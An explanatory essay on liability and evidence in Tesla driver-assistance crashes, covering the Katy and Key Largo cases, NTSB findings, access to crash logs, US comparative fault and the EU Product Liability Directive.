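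According to an arrest affidavit reported by KPRC (2026), the driver told first responders that the car was on "autopilot", and said that the last thing he remembered was using the system on a highway. Stempel and Jones reported for Reuters that he also told police he had changed the music and eventually passed out.

On 22 June, NHTSA opened an investigation. Later that day Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The NTSB announced its own investigation two days later and published its first findings on 15 July in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026).

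| Early claim | The NTSB's preliminary findings |
|---|---|
| The driver: the car was on "autopilot" | He had engaged Full Self-Driving, but overrode it before the crash |
| Elluswamy: the driver pressed the accelerator to 100% | The same |
| Elluswamy: the car reached 73 mph | More than 70 mph, on a street with a 30 mph limit |
| Elluswamy: the pedal was still pressed after the crash | Not mentioned |

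Tesla's main claim held up, and the driver's was incomplete. Some news coverage was less accurate than either. Transport Topics (2026) reported Elluswamy as saying that the system was not engaged, although the post it quoted said only that the driver had overridden it. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* said the NTSB's findings showed that the driver, not the software, had caused the crash, but the NTSB has not determined a cause. The Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) was more careful, but its headline still goes further than the findings.

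The findings are probably a less independent confirmation of Tesla's account than Covering Katy News suggested. Tesla, the affidavit and the NTSB all relied on data from the same car, Tesla is a party to the investigation, and the NTSB has not explained who decoded the data. Security video confirms the car's path but cannot show the pedal. The car's EDR could provide a better check because it should have stored the accelerator's position.

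### What remains open in Katy

According to court records described in FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*, the system had switched on the left turn signal and started to turn left when the driver pressed the accelerator. The steering wheel then turned right, and the car headed for the house. Electrek reports that the accelerator was fully pressed for about six seconds, and that investigators found no mechanical failure, stuck pedal or interference from a floor mat.

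Nobody has publicly established who or what turned the wheel to the right. The word "overrode" does not settle this. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* explains that in Autopilot, Tesla's older system, pressing the accelerator overrides the cruise control but leaves the automatic steering, collision warning and emergency brake active. It says it is uncertain whether Full Self-Driving works the same way.

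It is also unclear why the driver kept pressing the accelerator. He might have done so deliberately, mistaken it for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on it. Medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, but they may not rule out a brief faint or sleep. According to court records, there were searches on his phone in May about the system being too timid. The searches might explain why he pressed the pedal at a turn, but they are poor evidence about why he held it down.

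In all three histories, the car would presumably not have reached 73 mph without the driver's foot on the pedal. Investigators can therefore be fairly sure that the pressure on the pedal was a cause, even though they do not know the reason for it. Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, and the reason matters a great deal for that charge.

The claim that the automation played no part is much less well supported. It may be right if the driver turned the wheel and no safeguard could have acted at that speed. If the software was still steering, its steering may also have been a cause. If the emergency brake was active but did not respond to the house, investigators would have to ask whether it could have prevented the death. They might be able to tell which of these happened from the steering and braking records. They cannot tell from Elon Musk's comment that Full Self-Driving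 "drives slowly through neighborhood streets", because it describes how the system usually behaves.

### When a company releases part of the log

After the Mountain View crash in 2018, Tesla published part of the car's log while it was a party to the NTSB's investigation. The company said the driver had received several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party for releasing information the board had not yet verified, and warned that incomplete releases encourage speculation about the cause. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

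The NTSB's preliminary report that June added that the warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash, and that in the last seconds the car had steered left and then accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph. Tesla's statements were accurate, but a reader with only those statements would probably have placed more responsibility on the driver.

A partial log released by the company is hard to interpret because the company has seen the whole log and chosen what to publish. Its silence may also be informative. Suppose the log clears the company in half of all crashes, and the company publishes data in 90% of those cases but in only 10% of the others. When it publishes nothing, there is a 10% chance that the log would have cleared it. But if its lawyers forbid every release during an investigation, outsiders can learn nothing from its silence. Outsiders seldom know the company's publishing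 habits, which they would need to know before drawing any conclusion.

### Who should have access?

There are good reasons to withhold some records. A car's log can reveal where someone lives and works, and may include photographs of the driver's face. Detailed sensor data might help competitors copy a product. Early publication can also be unfair to a person who may face trial. In Katy, Tesla accused the driver in a post nine days before the sheriff announced the driver's arrest.

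These reasons are weaker for log entries that show whether the automation was on, who was steering and whether the brake engaged, because those entries reveal little about how the software works. Fairness can also favor access, since a defendant may need the steering and braking data to dispute the company's account. The victim's family, who have sued Tesla, may need it too, and their lawyers told FOX 26 Houston that they intended to analyze the crash data themselves. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an earlier case, the plaintiffs' experts recovered data that Tesla had said it could not find.

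Several arrangements already exist or have support from the NTSB:

| Arrangement | Who gets the information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides | Whoever the company chooses | The company can select what favors it |
| Public crash reports | Everyone, after redactions | Summaries only, with many crashes missing |
| NTSB investigation | Investigators and parties, then the public through the docket | Covers few crashes, and families cannot be parties |
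| Automatic crash notification | The manufacturer, which then reports to NHTSA | Shows that a crash happened, but not necessarily why |
| Required recording of automation data | In the US, the car's owner and anyone with permission or a legal exception | A fixed list may omit the decisive entry |

Voluntary recording is also too unreliable, because evidence about a fatal crash could depend on a privacy setting the driver chose months earlier. Ford's drivers had to agree to share data when they first activated BlueCruise, but could later opt out and keep using the system.

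Mandatory recording seems the best starting point for road vehicles. The European Union's rule covers the 30 seconds before a crash. If NHTSA added automation data to Part 563, as the NTSB has asked, police and independent experts could presumably read it with commercial tools, without the company's help. Investigators could still examine camera images and detailed software records in confidence.

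Recording rules would not prevent selective publication, but regulators could require a company that publishes part of a log to release the control data for the same seconds, with personal details removed. In the Katy case, Tesla would have had to publish what the steering and the emergency brake were doing while the driver's foot was on the accelerator.

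## How do courts divide responsibility among systems, makers and users?

The NTSB is investigating the death in Katy to find out why it happened and help prevent similar accidents, while the family suing Tesla will ask a court to decide who must pay and how much. A court can hold responsible only people and organizations that can legally be sued, which excludes software. A claim about a braking program therefore becomes a claim against the company that designed, sold or operated it, or against the person who misused it.

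In 2017 the European Parliament suggested studying a legal status for the most sophisticated robots, under which a robot might owe damages. But a robot could pay only what its owner or maker had given it, so a company could use this status to limit its losses. The EU did not adopt the idea.

If one company made every system in a car, a claimant may not have to prove which one failed. The claimant usually still has to prove that the company was careless or sold a defective product, a question that a safety board can leave open.

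### What a claimant has to prove

US courts usually start with the but-for test, which requires the claimant to show that the accident more likely than not would have been avoided without the defendant's failure. A chance of exactly 50% is not enough. Suppose again that a louder alert and a better emergency brake would each have had an independent 50% chance of preventing a crash. If one company should have supplied both, the claimant can win by pointing to the combined 75% chance. If two companies should have supplied one each, the claimant may lose against both, because each company's failure accounts for only a 50% chance.

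The but-for test would also excuse both companies if either of two harmful commands was enough to cause the damage. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of US law that judges often follow, treats two such acts as multiple sufficient causes. Each counts as a factual cause if it alone would have caused the harm at the same time. Halpern's modified definition makes each command only part of a cause, but a court can hold both companies liable. The Restatement's rule doesn't cover a command that an arbiter ignored, because that command never took effect.

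The harm must also be closely enough connected to the defendant's conduct, a requirement called proximate cause. This often depends on what the defendant could have foreseen. A manufacturer that should have expected a driver's carelessness may still be liable.

### One loss of $100,000 under two rules

Under comparative fault, a court assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault and reduces the claimant's damages by the claimant's own share. In most US states, claimants who bear more than half the fault recover nothing.

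Suppose a bystander who did nothing wrong loses $100,000. A jury assigns 50% of the responsibility to the carmaker, 30% to a sensor maker and 20% to the driver. The sensor maker is bankrupt. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the bystander can collect the whole amount from any of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover the others' shares.

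| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander receives | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| Carmaker's final cost | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Driver's final cost | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Sensor company pays | Nothing | Nothing |

The percentages are the same in both columns, but who bears the bankrupt company's $30,000 depends on the rule. Some states divide the missing share among the remaining parties, so here the carmaker would pay about $71,400 and the driver about $28,600. The choice of rule matters more when a product contains software from many small suppliers, because any of them may be unable to pay.

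### What jurors may learn from the NTSB

Federal law (49 U.S.C. § 1154(b)) bars any part of an NTSB accident report from evidence in a damages suit over a matter the report mentions. The NTSB's regulations apply this rule to reports containing the board's conclusions, including the probable cause, but not to investigators' factual reports, which courts can admit. Investigators can testify about facts they established but can't give opinions on the cause.

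In a suit over the Philadelphia crash, jurors could therefore see the log entry for the stationary Elantra, but not the NTSB's conclusion that Ford's approach to speed management contributed. Excluding the board's conclusions encourages companies to cooperate with investigators and stops the NTSB from indirectly deciding lawsuits. But it also means jurors hear about causation mainly from experts whom the parties pay, though those experts can work from the same facts as the board.

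In *Benavides v. Tesla*, which produced the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash, the judge had to decide which evidence about other crashes jurors could see. According to Midpage (2025), an automated summary of a pretrial ruling, she allowed factual NTSB reports on other crashes but excluded the board's own reports and recommendations. She also allowed evidence of three earlier Tesla crashes but excluded a collection of 229 incidents, because the plaintiffs had not given enough detail to show that they were similar. A long list of crashes might have persuaded jurors that Autopilot was dangerous in general without showing what it did in this crash.

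### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph. The car continued to steer. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car ran a stop sign where the road ended at a T-junction. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

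The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. About 66 seconds earlier, it had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake, and Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency brake.

Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate argued that Autopilot had three design defects:

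- Tesla let drivers use it on roads for which the company had not designed it. The plaintiffs' experts said that General Motors already prevented this with its own system.
- It did too little to keep drivers attentive. In three months it had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention, but he could restore it by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again.
- It neither warned him nor braked for the obstacles it had detected.

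The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that its design had encouraged McGee to rely on the car. McGee testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

Tesla blamed McGee alone. He had admitted that he was not watching the road and that he knew it was his job to do so. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that he might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car available in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

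The experts' concessions weakened the argument about overreliance, because nobody could reconstruct McGee's decision to reach for the phone. Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless found enough evidence for a jury to decide. She noted that under Florida law an injury can have several proximate causes, and a defendant's conduct need not be the main one.

One of the plaintiffs' experts, Missy Cummings, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brake or the brake had failed on its own. The plaintiffs said the systems depended heavily on each other and described the relationship between them as "opaque". This uncertainty mattered less because Tesla was answerable for both systems. If two companies had supplied them, each could have blamed the other.

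### The crash data Tesla said it did not have

After a crash, a Tesla's computer assembles a package of data called a snapshot. Engineers can use it to make a video showing what the software detected and planned. The plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched its servers and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, the plaintiffs' technical expert was a hacker known online as greentheonly. He found the data within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. He did not testify at the trial.

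The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy evidence, and asked for a default judgment or, failing that, an order treating the defect as proved. Judge Bloom refused both in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intended to avoid producing the data, but called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete its copy of the data. That testimony is troubling, but it does not show why anyone did so.

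Both sides used the recovered data at trial. Tesla's lawyer said the video showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn him. Both could be right, because the driver's inattention and the car's inaction can each be a but-for cause of the crash.

The video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away, less than two seconds before impact at 62 mph. Under the NTSB's assumptions about hard braking, a car needs about 146 feet to stop from that speed, so an emergency brake that reacted almost immediately might have narrowly prevented the collision. A warning at that point would have helped much less, because a driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond would have covered about 136 feet before braking.

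The plaintiffs also said that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. A warning then might have prevented the crash, but a system can detect an object without recognizing that the car will hit it. Tesla said it had designed the emergency braking system for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one.

### The verdict and the appeal

The jury returned its verdict on 1 August 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). It found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled, but the jury still assigned him a share.

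The jurors valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and the estate's at about $59 million. Tesla was held 33% responsible, so it owed $23.1 million and $19.5 million of these. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so more than 80% of what Tesla owed did not depend on its share of responsibility.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued, among other things, that evidence about the missing data had prejudiced the jury even though Bloom had found no bad faith. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she rejected the request in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

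Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which other business groups joined, argues that companies will stop adding safety features if juries can punish them for not adding more. This argument is reasonable for automatic braking, which can cause accidents when it reacts to a false alarm, but less persuasive for limiting Autopilot to suitable roads if a competitor was already limiting its own system that way.

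Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

### What do 67% and 33% measure?

Under the Restatement, jurors assign shares by considering the nature of each party's conduct, including the party's awareness of the risk, and how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm. The Restatement gives no formula for combining these factors. Because the shares reflect both, the verdict does not mean that McGee supplied 67% of the physical cause.

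Suppose one jury thinks that a driver and a carmaker contributed equally to a crash, but that the driver was twice as careless. Another jury thinks they were equally careless, but that the driver's conduct was twice as strong a cause. Both juries could reasonably assign 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to the carmaker. A reader who saw only these percentages could not tell whether a jury thought the driver was more careless or contributed more to the crash.

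The comparison is even harder in a product case. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective design without having been careless, so jurors may be comparing a driver's carelessness with a flaw in a machine. A formal share such as the Shapley value, by contrast, divides a defined quantity. The 33% also covers Tesla as a company, without dividing responsibility among the steering, the driver monitoring and the emergency brake.

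The same percentages of fault can have different effects depending on who was injured. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing for his own injuries. Tesla owed more than $42 million in compensation because the victims were bystanders.

### The European Union's new rules

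The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and makes companies liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. Private parties generally cannot sue each other under a directive until it becomes national law, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait to benefit fully.

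A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make a company disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, but it can require the company to present complicated data in an understandable form. If the company does not disclose the required evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

That presumption does not depend on bad faith. In a case like *Benavides*, the missing snapshot could have counted against Tesla even if the company had lost track of it innocently. Tesla could then have tried to rebut the presumption, which might have lapsed once the data turned up.

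Courts must also presume a defect if a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. A company can rebut any of these presumptions.

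Industry critics worry that courts will regard nearly all AI as too complex to prove anything about, leaving companies to disprove the claims against them. The directive does not define "excessively difficult" precisely, so national courts may well apply the phrase differently.

Companies liable for the same damage, including the maker of a defective component, are jointly and severally liable. A third party's conduct does not reduce what a company owes the victim, though the victim's own fault can. If these rules had applied in Key Largo, Tesla would have owed the full compensation and could have tried to recover part of it from McGee.

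The directive also requires courts to consider how other products might foreseeably affect the one in question, if people can be expected to use them together. This could help when two systems disrupt each other. But the directive protects individuals against injury, property damage and loss of personal data, so a business that lost sales in the AWS outage could not use it.

### When nobody can show which system caused the harm

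Suppose programs from two unrelated companies could each have destroyed a customer's data, and no surviving log shows which one did. Even if the customer proves that both products were defective, each company can blame the other's program. Courts and legal scholars have proposed several ways to deal with this.

A court could make each company prove that it was not responsible. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could clear himself. That seems fair when both defendants behaved badly, but it would be much less fair to a company whose program had worked properly and whose logs were lost. The Restatement therefore requires the claimant to prove wrongful conduct by every defendant.

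In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a woman injured by a drug her mother had taken to claim from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. The companies had made the drug to the same formula, so each one's sales roughly reflected the harm it had caused. Market share would be a less reliable measure for driving programs because they differ from one another, and a company with many cars on the road may have the safest software.

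Another proposal is to divide the loss according to the probability that each program caused it. If there was a 60% chance that one program destroyed data worth $100,000 and a 40% chance that the other did, their makers would pay $60,000 and $40,000. The Principles of European Tort Law, drafted by a group of scholars, include a version of this rule. The rule avoids giving a claimant everything at 51% and nothing at 49%, and over many similar cases each company would pay for about as much harm as it caused. In any single case, though, one company pays for harm it did not cause. The probabilities may also be little better than guesses, since the error rates needed to calculate them are often private.

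In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed joint and several liability for companies that cooperate to supply parts of one "commercial and technological unit", if the victim can show that some part of it caused the harm. The companies could agree in advance how to share the cost, and they are better placed than the victim to find the fault. But a small supplier might have to pay far more than its role justified, and courts would have to decide which parts belong to a unit. The rule would not cover the robot and the taxi in West Hollywood, because their makers were not working together.

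The same group proposed that if a company fails to record data it should have logged, or to give the victim reasonable access to them, the court should presume the facts that the data were needed to prove. This is probably the most attractive of the proposals for automated systems, because it puts the burden on whoever could have prevented the uncertainty. It would need an exception for records lost in a crash through no fault of the company, and it would not help if every company had kept proper logs but the decisive event happened between their systems.

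Insurance can separate paying the victim from settling the cause. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a vehicle that causes an accident while driving itself pays the victim first, and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The victim must still show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not which component failed. If the insurer decides that a long technical dispute with a manufacturer would cost more than it could recover, nobody finds out which system was at fault.
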